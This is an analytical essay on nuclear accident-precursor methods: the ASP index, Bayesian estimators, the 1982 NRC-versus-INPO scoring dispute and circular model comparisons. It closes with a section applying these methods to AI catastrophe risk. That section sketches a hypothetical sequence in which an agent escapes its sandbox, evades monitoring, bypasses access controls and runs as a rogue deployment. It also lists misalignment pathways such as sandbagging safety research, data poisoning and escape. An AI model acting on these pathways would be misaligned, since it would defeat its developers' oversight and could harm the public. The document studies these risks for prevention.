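However, gaps in reporting and in the plant models lower the estimate. No one knows whether this effect outweighs the double counting, so the sum is not a safe upper limit on the accident rate.

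### Ways to remove the double counting

The most direct fix is to score only one kind of event. An analyst who scores only initiating events, always at the model's usual failure probabilities, counts *ab* once, but *b* then comes entirely from the model. If the analyst scores only the periods without a safeguard, *a* comes from the model instead.

Another fix is to estimate *a* and *b* separately from experience and multiply them. In the example, 500 power losses in 10,000 reactor-years give 0.05 per year, and a generator that was unavailable for 100 of those 10,000 years gives 0.01. This calculation uses the record of successes as well as failures. It works only if the generator is as reliable during a power loss as at other times, which is the assumption engineers hoped the precursors would test.

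Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, proposed an early version of this calculation, in which the probability of a core melt is the probability of a precursor multiplied by the probability that the rest of the system then fails. He took his starting estimate, or prior, from the Reactor Safety Study and updated it using the number of precursors and the absence of a core melt.

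An example with invented numbers shows how much such an update can change the estimate. Suppose an analyst's initial belief about the rest of the system carries the weight of one failure in 100 trials. After 50 precursors without an accident, the estimated failure probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150. If the initial belief had carried the weight of one failure in 10,000 trials, the same 50 precursors would have lowered the estimate only to 1 in 10,050. Fifty precursors provide good evidence of how often precursors happen, but almost none about a final safeguard that may fail once in 10,000 demands.

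The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. One response is to treat the prior's parameters as uncertain. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies this method to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident and reports more consistent results than the conventional Bayesian method gives.

Estimation is also harder because a safeguard's failure probability generally differs between normal and accident conditions, though the two are related. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) addresses this with a joint prior over both probabilities and the link between them. If a generator keeps failing its monthly tests, an analyst should worry more about how it would run in a storm, but the tests cannot show exactly how much more. Analysts have to estimate the link from engineering judgment or from the few events in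 which the generator was actually needed.

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the sum of the scores overestimates the accident rate and developed a Bayesian method that uses both failures and successes. They also proposed expressing the result as the probability that at least one core damage accident would have happened in a given period, which, unlike a sum of scores, can never exceed 1. For 100 reactors with a rate of 1.1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the Poisson formula gives about a 0.1% chance of an accident in a year.

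Cooke and Goossens (1990), Bier (1993) and Abramson (1994) also proposed estimators. Martz (1998), in *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared all three with the sum of scores to find out how much the sum's bias matters in practice, which people in the field had been asking for years. The study, done at Los Alamos National Laboratory for the NRC, applied the four methods to several classes of reactor, using the combined precursors from 1990 to 1993.

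Martz notes that he could compare the estimators only with each other, because the true average CDF is unknown. Any conclusion about bias therefore has to rest on theory. If one method gives half the rate of another on the same precursors, we cannot tell from the data which is closer to the true rate.

A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the true accident rate and can see how far each method's estimate is from it. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators this way to help analysts choose among them. But a simulated plant has only the dependencies the researcher builds in, so a method that does well there could still fail at a real plant where a single flood can disable two safeguards. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, reviewed the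 program's methods and sensibly concluded that the program is useful but its results need more careful interpretation.

### A few events supply most of the total

Even with no double counting and perfectly accurate scores, the estimate would be uncertain, because the events that happen in a given period depend on chance. Wheatley and colleagues recommend treating the number of precursors as a Poisson variable and each score as an independent draw from a distribution between zero and one. Under these assumptions, the square root of the sum of the squared scores is an estimate of the total's standard deviation.

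For the three events at the start of this section, this is about 10⁻³, nearly as large as the total of 1.1×10⁻³. The biggest event supplies 91% of the total and the two smaller ones add almost no information about the accident rate, so the estimate is about as uncertain as a count of one. For a single event in 100 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 4,000 reactor-years to one in 18.

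Real precursor records have the same shape. Sattison tabulates the precursors from 1987 to 1997 by score. The shares in the last column below are approximate because they are calculated with every event at the geometric midpoint of its band.

| Score | Precursors, 1987–1997 | Approximate share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 | 31% |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 58 | 60% |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 84 | 9% |
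| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 87 | 1% |

The 87 mildest precursors together add less to the estimated accident rate than one event in the top band. Dropping events that score below 10⁻⁶ therefore has little effect on the estimate, but missing or misjudging one serious event could change it substantially. The number of precursors, by contrast, depends mainly on the many events near the threshold.

The concentration has been even greater in recent years. Two power losses make up about 65% of Hunter's total for 2015 to 2024. If serious events occurred at random at a constant average rate of two per decade, a decade would have a 14% chance of having none and a 14% chance of having four or more. Hunter's total would have been 35% of its actual value with no such events, and 165% with four of similar size. A nearly fivefold difference between two decades could therefore be due to chance.

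Assuming that events are independent also understates the uncertainty. For 2009 to 2018, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 26 precursors in which reactors lost outside power. Two tornadoes caused five of them, and one earthquake caused another two. Because a single storm or earthquake can cause several precursors, the yearly total varies more than it would under a Poisson model.

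### The Accident Sequence Precursor index

The NRC publishes its own version of the sum, called the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) index. In its original form, the index for a given year is the sum of the scores divided by the number of reactor operating years. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, gave the values for 1992 to 1997, and Travers (1999), in the next *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, extended them by a year:

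| Year | ASP index per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.5×10⁻⁵ |
| 1993 | 8.9×10⁻⁶ |
| 1994 | 3.0×10⁻⁵ |
| 1995 | 2.2×10⁻⁶ |
| 1996 | 2.4×10⁻⁵ |
| 1997 | 4.6×10⁻⁷ |
| 1998 | 5.8×10⁻⁶ |
| Average | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |

The 1994 value is 65 times the 1997 value, but American reactors are very unlikely to have become 65 times safer in three years. A single event accounts for almost nine-tenths of the 1998 total. A tornado cut off outside power at Davis-Besse, which scored 5.6×10⁻⁴. Without it, the 1998 index would have been below 10⁻⁶.

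The exposure figure can also cause problems. Travers first gave the 1997 index as 6.2×10⁻⁷ and a year later as 4.6×10⁻⁷, about a quarter lower. The five scores published for 1997 add up to about 5.1×10⁻⁵, which implies about 82 reactor-years for the first figure and 110 for the second. The staff may at first have left out the time when reactors were not running.

Besides the double counting, Travers lists several obstacles to reading the index as a CDF. Working out the exact relationship between the scores and CDF requires a great deal of detail, data on particular types of precursor are sparse, and a full calculation would have to account for events that did not occur. The NRC therefore used the scores mainly to track relative changes, and considered the index good enough only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

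The current version, the integrated ASP index, makes up for the one-year cap on degraded conditions by also counting a long-lasting fault's score in earlier years when the fault was present. In an NRC example, a fault introduced in 2007 and discovered in 2011 adds its score of 5×10⁻⁶ to the index for each of three years.

This is a more complete measure of past risk, but it makes recent years look safer than they were. Inspectors have had many years to find the faults that existed in 1999, and each one they find raises the 1999 value. Today's value omits existing faults that have not yet been found. The effect could be large, since 23 of the 90 degraded conditions from 2009 to 2018 had lasted ten years or more, and nine dated from the plant's construction. From 1999 to 2018, 38 precursors that dated from construction made up about 26% of the total risk. The degraded reactor vessel head at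 Davis-Besse in 2002 made up another 24%.

The NRC found a steep decline in the integrated index over those 20 years (p = 0.00001) and attributed it mainly to Davis-Besse and to serious long-term faults early in the period. Some real improvement seems likely, but an index calculated this way would tend to fall even if the fleet's safety never changed. Hunter found no significant trend in the index from 2015 to 2024 (p = 0.7).

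### Trends when the methods change

NRC staff look for trends by fitting a line to the logarithm of the data. The NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* uses Poisson regression for the number of precursors, with ln(λ) = α + βt, where λ is the rate at which precursors occur and t is the year. A β of −0.05 would mean a decline of about 5% a year. For the index, the guidance uses an ordinary regression of the same form. Taking logarithms makes the fit steadier by reducing the influence of a year like 1994, but it also gives less weight to the bad years that contribute most of the risk. The average of the seven index values above is 1.2×10⁻⁵, while their geometric mean is only 6.6×10⁻⁶.

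In either regression, the p-value measures how easily chance could have produced the trend, but it doesn't account for changes in how analysts choose or score events. If the NRC adopts a more detailed model halfway through the period and the new model gives lower scores, the regression will show a decline, and more data will make the decline look more certain.

The program has changed its methods often. Sattison describes new event trees for classes of plants in the mid-1980s, revised classes for 1987 and again for 1988, and different screening rules for 1988 to 1992. For 1992, analysts began giving credit for extra equipment and procedures, and plant operators began reviewing the analyses before publication. Analysts began using models of individual plants with the 1994 events. The number of precursors fell from 27 in 1992 to 16 in 1993 and nine in 1994. Safer plants and models that produced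 lower risk estimates could each explain part of this fall.

The best evidence of the problem comes from 1982 and 1983, which the program originally skipped and did not finish analyzing until 1997. Forester, in *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, describes 109 precursors for those two years, all with scores of at least 10⁻⁶, or about 55 a year. Earlier analysts, using older methods, had found 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981 combined, or 29 a year, and 33 with scores of at least 10⁻⁶ for 1984. The apparent near doubling in 1982 and 40% drop in 1984 are far more likely to come from the analysts of the 1990s counting events that their predecessors had passed over than from real changes in the number of precursors.

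Sattison concludes that, because of all these changes, the program's reports should not be used to derive overall risk trends. NRC staff had nonetheless tested for trends across many of them. Using data from 1984 to 1997, Travers reported significant declines in every class of precursor except the most serious, those scoring above 10⁻³. A year later, Travers wrote that the decline in this class would also become significant if 1999 passed without another such event. These events averaged one every two or three years, so a year without one would not have been unusual.

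To separate the effect of safer plants from that of changed methods, analysts would have to score the old events again with the current models. In the foreword to the report by Cottrell and colleagues, the head of the NRC's risk analysis division wrote that the agency would reanalyze the events of 1969 to 1981 once it had settled on its methods. By 1998 the staff had decided against rescoring earlier events. Travers acknowledged that better modeling may have reduced the number of precursors, but said that measuring the effect would take too many resources and that the staff did not expect the result to change their understanding much. That expectation is hard to accept without the calculation, because the score for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 fell by a factor of 70 when analysts reanalyzed it. A comparison within a single decade is more reliable, provided the rules stayed the same.

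## Comparing the precursor record with nuclear risk models

Analysts can convert precursor scores into an accident rate and compare it with the core damage frequency (CDF) that a risk model predicts. The NRC's contractors made the first such comparison in their 1982 precursor report. Their rate was about 30 to 90 times higher than the one in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the nuclear industry disputed it. Much of the dispute was about how to score a few serious events. It also raised the broader problem that analysts check risk models against scores that each usually come partly from a risk model.

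### The first comparison

The 1982 study drew on about 19,400 event reports covering 432 reactor-years of US operation. Analysts screened the abstracts, which left 529 events, and then picked the 169 precursors through a detailed review. According to *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), the scores included a 90% chance of repair if someone could easily correct the fault from the control room and a 50% chance if someone had to go to the equipment. The analysts gave no credit for repair if it couldn't be done quickly.

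The 1982 study used these scores to estimate the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7×10⁻³ to 4.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the 1982 range implies severe core damage every two to six years on average, while the older figure implies a core melt about every 200 years.

The accident at Three Mile Island accounts for much of this gap. One accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 2.3×10⁻³ per reactor-year, even before counting near misses. If the true rate had been 5×10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been only 2%. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, noted that commercial reactors in the free world had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by the time the report came out. Over that period, the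 chance rises to 7%. The accident was therefore evidence against the Reactor Safety Study, but not enough to refute it.

The near misses made the case look much stronger. Basin and colleagues list the 52 highest scores, nearly all of them 10⁻³ or more. Three Mile Island counts as 1 and the other 51 add up to 0.94, so by these scores the near misses together count as almost one more accident. Dividing the total of 1.94 by 432 reactor-years gives 4.5×10⁻³, the top of the published range. The bottom of the range is lower than the rate from Three Mile Island alone, presumably because the analysts roughly corrected for double counting.

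### The industry's scores

INPO rescored most of these 52 events and published its results in September 1982. All but one of its scores were lower than the originals. The most important disagreement was over the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, which the original analysts scored at 0.39 and INPO at less than 0.004.

Both groups used much the same event tree. After the reactor shut down, the crew had to keep water over the fuel. They could do this by pumping water in at high pressure, or by opening relief valves to lower the pressure and then using low-pressure pumps. Core damage required the high-pressure supply to fail, and then either the relief valves or the low-pressure pumps to fail as well. The two groups chose these probabilities:

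| Failure | 1982 report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Core damage, from these three steps | 0.33 | 0.0035 |

The last row for the 1982 report is 1 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33. The published figure is 0.39, and a later step, long-term cooling, presumably accounts for the difference.

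The first row matters most because changing only that number from 1 to 0.05 divides the score by 20, while the other two changes together divide it by about five. The 1982 analysts entered 1 because the fire had disabled the plant's main high-pressure systems. But one small pump, which normally served the control rods, kept running throughout the fire and could deliver about 100 gallons a minute at high pressure. According to a calculation that Basin and colleagues cite, about 218 gallons a minute would have kept the core covered from 40 minutes after the shutdown. The operators could have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve. They could also have started a spare pump or borrowed one from the neighboring reactor.

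They did none of these things, because they had chosen to lower the pressure instead. That worked until the relief valves lost their air supply and closed, and the crew needed about three and a half hours to get them working again. INPO's 0.05 also gave credit for repairs under way on other equipment. It amounts to a judgment that the crew would have found some way to supply enough high-pressure water 19 times out of 20. A score of 1 seems too harsh, since the crew had a working pump and several ways to increase the flow. But the 0.05 is hard to check, because there is no set of similar fires that would show how often crews succeed.

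The gap was even wider for the 1978 event at Rancho Seco, where the plant lost its instruments and feedwater. The 1982 analysts scored it at 0.25 and INPO at less than 0.0004, a difference of about 700 times. Adding up each group's scores for the near misses, without Three Mile Island, shows how much the choice of analyst matters:

| Near misses | 1982 report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | Below 0.0036 |
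| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | Below 0.0004 |
| The other 49 events | 0.30 | Below 0.026 |
| Total | 0.94 | Below 0.03 |
| Total per reactor-year | 2.2×10⁻³ | Below 7×10⁻⁵ |

INPO did not rescore four of the 49 events. If those four kept their 1982 scores, INPO's limit would rise to about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

The 1982 scores for the near misses suggest that the Reactor Safety Study underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 40. INPO's scores for the same events agree with the study to within a factor of about two. Almost all of the difference comes from the probabilities assigned to steps that never happened. INPO's agreement with the study is less impressive than it looks, because INPO justified its lower figure for the high-pressure supply at Browns Ferry with a diagram of possible failures taken from the study itself.

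### The 1983 review

Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, a consulting firm that had done much of the 1982 analysis as a subcontractor to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The firm set up their panel in November 1982 because of the criticism. The review they called independent was the firm's assessment of its own work.

They defended the screening of events and the ranking of precursors, but largely abandoned the total. They said the estimated accident rate was an indicator of the industry's past performance and should not be confidently treated as an absolute frequency. In their view, comparing it with the CDF from one plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is meaningless in itself, although examining the reasons for a difference could still be useful. They blamed much of the controversy on a chart in the 1982 report that plotted the precursor estimate next to the results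 of several risk studies.

Their reasons were mostly practical. The 1982 analysts had used average failure rates for the whole US fleet and stated no uncertainty for their numbers, but the estimated reliability of one important safety system varied by a factor of up to 100 between plants. INPO complained that the analysts had counted partial failures as complete ones. At Davis-Besse in December 1977, for example, the emergency feedwater pumps started but lost speed control. INPO held that the system had not lost its function and that the event was not a precursor.

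Plants had also changed. Operators had often fixed the faults they reported, so failures from the early 1970s were a poor guide to the same equipment in 1980. These changes are a good reason not to use the total as a forecast. They count less against the comparison with the Reactor Safety Study, which was published in the middle of the period and described plants of that time.

The defense of the ranking is not fully convincing either. The panel argued, among other things, that the top events, including Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, were the ones experts would have expected. But Rancho Seco, third in the 1982 report, came 16th in INPO's ranking, and the report's 44th event had INPO's second-highest score. The panel accepted that a different scoring scheme could give an equally valid ranking. The report's ranking was good enough for the panel's main purpose, which was to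 decide which events deserved a closer look. The panel recommended that plant operators review all 529 events from the first screening, since a minor event at one plant could be serious at another.

### Comparisons with the later record

The estimate fell sharply in the next report. Sattison gives a rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for 1980 and 1981, about a fourteenth of the 2.3×10⁻³ he gives for 1969 to 1979. Precursors were about as frequent as before but less serious. He reports three explanations: some systems had become more reliable, plants had added protective features, and the failures in each event were less closely linked. The new rate was still about three times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. It also covers only two years, neither of which had an accident or an event as serious as the Browns Ferry fire, so part of the fall could be due to luck.

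By the 2000s the NRC's staff found no conflict between the precursor record and the models. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reports that the average yearly sum of precursor scores from 1993 to 2004 was of the same order of magnitude as the core damage frequency in both the NRC's and the licensees' models. He adds the usual cautions about omitted hazards and double counting.

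Wheatley and colleagues compared a longer record with the models. They estimate that the US rate fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and credit the safety improvements the NRC required in response. They conclude that the record supports current model estimates below 10⁻⁴ for US plants, and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to external hazards. Their figures for several fleets are below, in units of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with accidents listed separately from other precursors.

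| Fleet | Reactor-years | Major accidents | Other precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,300 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | None | 0.6 |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | None | 1.1 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The US figure since 1980 is 6×10⁻⁵, close to the median of about 5×10⁻⁵ from US plant models. Wheatley and colleagues put its range at 4×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁵.

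They note that the estimate does not apply to any particular plant, assumes that the NRC's analyses are complete and representative, and may miss much of the risk from rare events that are worse than the plants were designed to withstand. For the fleets outside the United States, they did not have a risk model's score for each event, so they converted ratings from the international scale for nuclear events into rough probabilities. They call the results very imprecise.

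The row for Japan, South Korea and India shows how seriously omitting rare events can affect an estimate. The 12.1 in that row comes from the 2011 tsunami, including the near misses at Fukushima Daini. Including the tsunami raises the estimate for these countries nearly tenfold from 1.4×10⁻⁴, which is similar to the estimate for Europe and Canada. An analyst who had done this calculation in 2010 would have had little reason to think the region was unusual.

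The size of the US decline is also uncertain. Real improvements probably explain much of it, but the changes in models and selection rules over these decades probably explain some of it.

### Why the comparison is partly circular

The agreement between the later record and the models would be strong evidence if the two were independent. They are not, for the following reasons:

1. A near miss's score is the probability of the steps that did not happen, given the steps that did.
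2. Analysts take the probabilities of the steps that did not happen from a risk model.
3. If the model's probability for one of those steps is too low, the score is too low as well.
4. The model's CDF uses the same probability, so it is too low for the same reason.

Comparing the sum of the scores with the CDF therefore cannot reveal the error. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) confirms that the second premise is standard practice.

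The algebra is simple for a single accident sequence. Suppose that a model puts the rate of an initiating event at *f* per year and the probability that all the safeguards then fail at *p*. Its CDF is *f* × *p*. If the event actually happens at a rate of *g* per year, and the analyst scores each one at *p*, the precursor estimate is *g* × *p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

precursor estimate / model CDF = *g* / *f*

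The safeguards' failure probability cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that the safeguards in the earlier power-loss example, with its CDF of 10⁻⁵, are 100 times worse than the model assumes. The true CDF is then 10⁻³, but if power losses occur at the expected rate, the precursor estimate still matches the model's 10⁻⁵, and the model passes the test.

Using one organization's model to score events and another's to predict the CDF helps only if the two models were built separately. The NRC and the licensee each have their own model of a plant, but Reyes describes how NRC staff compared their models with the licensees' in detail and revised them to resolve the differences. The resulting CDFs differed by no more than 15% to 20%. This agreement helps settle disputes between the two sides, but both models could share the same mistake as a result.

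The objection applies less to the 1982 report than to later work. The report calculated failure probabilities from the event reports wherever possible, instead of taking them from the Reactor Safety Study, and found a large disagreement with the study. Later analysts scored events with the same kind of model they were checking, and found agreement. The plants had certainly become safer in the meantime, and the models more realistic, but the method guaranteed some agreement.

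The circularity also weakens as an event comes closer to core damage, because less of the score depends on the model. When a plant loses outside power and nothing else goes wrong, the score depends on the model's figures for every safeguard. If the generators also fail, only the figure for the steam-driven pump comes from the model. In a real accident, the score doesn't depend on the model at all. But events close to core damage are rare, and the many minor events provide the least evidence about the final safeguards.

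### Which parts of a model the record tests

The objection concerns the total, but a precursor record contains much more, including counts of initiating events. These counts can be used to check the rates that the model assumes for those events, without any conditional probabilities. The 1982 analysts found that losses of outside power lasting more than about half an hour occurred at a rate of about 0.04 per reactor-year, essentially the same as in the Reactor Safety Study.

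Failures of individual safeguards are a second direct test. The table gives the estimated probability that each of two safety systems would fail when needed. The first is the auxiliary feedwater system, which removes heat from a pressurized water reactor when the main feedwater stops. The second lowers the pressure in a boiling water reactor, as the crew had to do at Browns Ferry.

| System | 1982 report | INPO | Reactor Safety Study |
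|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater | 1.1×10⁻³ | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 3.7×10⁻⁵ |
| Pressure reduction | 2.7×10⁻² | 3.0×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻³ |

The feedwater row is the most useful comparison in the dispute. The 1982 figure rests on eight events, which the analysts counted as 6.1 failures after allowing for quick repairs. The figure implies that the system had to work about 5,500 times. The Reactor Safety Study's rate would predict about 0.2 failures in that many attempts. Even INPO's figure, equivalent to about one failure in 5,500, is six times the study's estimate, although it falls within the study's uncertainty range. Both critics and defenders of the report therefore put the system's failure rate above the study's central estimate, and neither had to guess how an accident would have unfolded.

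The record is less clear for pressure reduction. The 1982 figure is five times the study's and INPO's is slightly below it, so the result depends on which events count as failures.

Third, the record can test whether failures are independent, as the feedwater events show. At Turkey Point in Florida in May 1974, all three auxiliary feedwater pumps failed to start in a test, mainly because someone had overtightened the packing around their shafts. If each pump failed once in 100 tries for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together once in a million tries, but that calculation doesn't apply when a single maintenance error can disable them all. In April 1974 at Point Beach in Wisconsin, and again in November 1975 at nearby Kewaunee, clogged strainers stopped the flow of water to the pumps. More than half of the reports behind the feedwater estimate came from Westinghouse plants whose feedwater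 systems an NRC evaluation had rated as fairly reliable.

The licensee found a larger dependency at Point Beach in 2001. If the plant lost the compressed air that worked its instruments and valves, a design fault in one set of valves could have disabled every auxiliary feedwater pump at both reactors. The fault had existed since the plant was built about 30 years earlier. The NRC scored it at 6×10⁻⁴ for one reactor and 7×10⁻⁴ for the other, counting only one year of exposure. If a model had omitted the fault and given a typical CDF of 5×10⁻⁵, its estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than ten in each of those years. The shared fault existed regardless of the model used, though the size of the correction depends on the rest of the model.

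The NRC uses the precursor record to correct its risk models. It says one of the program's aims is to provide feedback on how the models treat common-cause failures and operators' attempts at recovery.

Some parts of a model remain almost untested, however many precursors analysts collect. The main ones are the last safeguards in each sequence, how equipment behaves in an accident, and what the crew would do if the first plan failed. Most of the failure counts in the 1982 report came from routine tests, which are weak evidence of how equipment would run in a damaged plant. The two scores for Browns Ferry differed so much because they depended on these parts of the model.

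### Events missing from the models

A precursor record can also reveal accident sequences that a model leaves out. The arithmetic in the previous sections cannot do this, because a sequence that is not in the model has no probability to multiply. Sattison notes that a noteworthy event with no place on the model may show that the model is inadequate. If part of an unlisted sequence has already happened, the model can be judged incomplete without estimating any probability.

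In an early case, the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey lost its feedwater in May 1979. The 1982 analysts scored the event at 0.016, one of the ten highest scores in the report. Operators could stop the normal circulation of water through the reactor by closing the valves in all its recirculation loops, and the plant later changed its procedures to forbid this. Basin and colleagues found that the plant's own risk assessment, then unpublished, did not include the event.

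Such omissions were still common decades later. Wheatley and colleagues write that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010, citing the NRC's 2010 report to its commissioners, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (SECY-10-0125). In an earlier report in the same series, Reyes gives a similar figure with a clearer definition. About 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved an initiating event or a type of failure that was not explicitly in the licensee's risk assessment of the plant where it happened. The 30% may be an updated version of the same measure, in which case it too would describe the licensees' models rather than the NRC's.

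Both percentages are shares of the number of precursors, most of which have low scores, so they don't show that the models miss a quarter or more of the risk. A modeler may also have left out an event on purpose because it seemed negligible, or covered it within a broader category. Reyes similarly cautions that an omitted event does not necessarily need its own place in the model. To measure the missing risk, an analyst would have to add the omitted sequences and recalculate the CDF. Still, about one precursor in four is a high proportion to miss for models that engineers had been refining since the 1970s, and it suggests that the models also omit some sequences that have not yet begun anywhere.

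The NRC's precursor program is not ideally designed to find unknown paths to core damage. Its analysts look mainly for events that resemble known paths, although reviewers can also refer an event for further analysis because it seems dangerous. They can easily discard an unusual event that caused no failure and matches no known path.

NASA's 2011 accident precursor handbook starts instead with anomalies, meaning any behavior that engineers did not expect, whether or not equipment failed. Analysts identify the physical mechanism behind an anomaly, then consider whether it could do more damage under other conditions, such as a different temperature, moment in the flight or part of the vehicle. This can reveal accident sequences that the existing analysis does not contain.

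Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Counting earlier flights with foam strikes as successes would have made the shuttle look safer after each one. Asking what a larger piece could do to the front edge of the wing could have exposed the danger, even without a reliable estimate of its probability.

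## What would count as a precursor to an AI catastrophe

Nuclear analysts agree on the accident they want to prevent, so they can recognize an event that included some of the steps leading to it. AI researchers have not agreed on which accident to prevent or on an event tree for it. They also classify events under several overlapping terms, and many of the events they collect would not count as precursors in the nuclear sense.

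| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to real harm | A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and the patient takes it |
| Near miss | An event that caused little or no harm but could have caused serious harm in slightly different circumstances | A pharmacist notices the wrong dose in time |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm, whether or not anything has happened | A hospital uses a chatbot that often gets doses wrong |
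| Evaluation result | A record of how an AI system behaved under conditions that a tester set up | The chatbot gets 4 of 100 test questions about doses wrong |
| Precursor | An observed event or condition that forms part of an accident sequence and leaves the accident materially more likely | An AI system escapes from its developer's control for an hour |

An event can fit more than one term. The Browns Ferry fire was an incident because it did damage, and it was also one of the worst nuclear precursors on record. A generator that fails a test harms nobody but can still be a precursor.

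The OECD runs a monitor that labels news stories about AI as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers a risk report from the AI developer Anthropic. The report may well be evidence of a hazard, but publishing it is not a step toward an accident, so the number of entries in such a monitor can't be used as a count of precursors.

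### Why a precursor needs a stated sequence

An event counts as a precursor only if someone can describe the rest of the accident sequence. A power cut at a reactor is a precursor to core damage, unlike one at an office building, because it leaves only a few backup systems protecting the core. Analysts also need the sequence to judge whether the event made the accident materially more likely, since that depends on which safeguards were left and how often they fail.

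Suppose that an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on its own, gets out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which its developer runs it. Whether this is a precursor depends on what would have to happen next. One possible sequence is:

1. An agent gets out of its sandbox.
2. The developer's monitoring raises no alarm in time.
3. The agent gets past access controls and obtains computing power that the developer does not supervise.
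4. The developer and other companies fail to find the agent and shut it down.

An observer could check whether each of these steps had happened. The sequence also ends at a definite point, before any mass harm. Nuclear analysts similarly end their sequences at core damage, although what people fear is the release of radioactive material. A comparable end state for AI is a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running outside their developer's control. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Other catastrophes need different end states. For example, a terrorist could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help and without a rogue agent, so events on that path need their own sequence and scores.

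Analysts can write the sequence after the event, as they sometimes did for the first nuclear precursor report, so requiring a sequence does not exclude the events that nobody anticipated, which are the most valuable. But an imaginative analyst can connect almost any event to a catastrophe in hindsight. Two rules would limit this. An observer must be able to see whether each remaining step happens, and the score must exceed a minimum that the analysts chose beforehand, as the NRC did with its threshold of 10⁻⁶.

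### AI risk models that could supply the sequences

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's risk assessment method to AI. An assessor starts from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and traces causal paths from each to harm in society. The assessor then estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm as a band, typically an order of magnitude wide, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands are wide because historical data on new kinds of disaster are too scarce to support exact probabilities.

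Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI assessors cannot simply copy the nuclear models. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine the known failure rates of the parts. Assessors cannot divide a neural network this way, and an AI system can develop failure modes that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare AI risk assessment to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

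The framework is a procedure, so it produces a testable prediction only if the assessor makes one. A probability band for the final catastrophe is as hard to check as any estimate of a very rare event. But an assessor could predict, for example, between 10 and 100 sandbox escapes per million agent-hours, and a developer could find from its logs within months that this was wrong. Such counts would be useful because the uncertainty multiplies across steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product can be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Measuring one step accurately would shrink that range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100.

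Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that the OECD's monitor picked up, contains a more specific model of misalignment. Roughly, Anthropic counts a model as misaligned when its internal computations would strike a fully informed and reasonable person as unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and could affect what it does. The report lists eight pathways to catastrophe:

- broad, deliberate underperformance on safety research
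- targeted sabotage of safety research
- hidden code that helps later misaligned models
- poisoned training data for later models
- escape to outside computers
- a lasting rogue deployment inside the company
- sabotage of research at other AI developers
- interference with decisions in major governments

Each could be the start of an event tree. Anthropic also breaks the risk into factors:

expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

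It applies this formula separately to known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. However, it describes the factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so nobody can multiply them.

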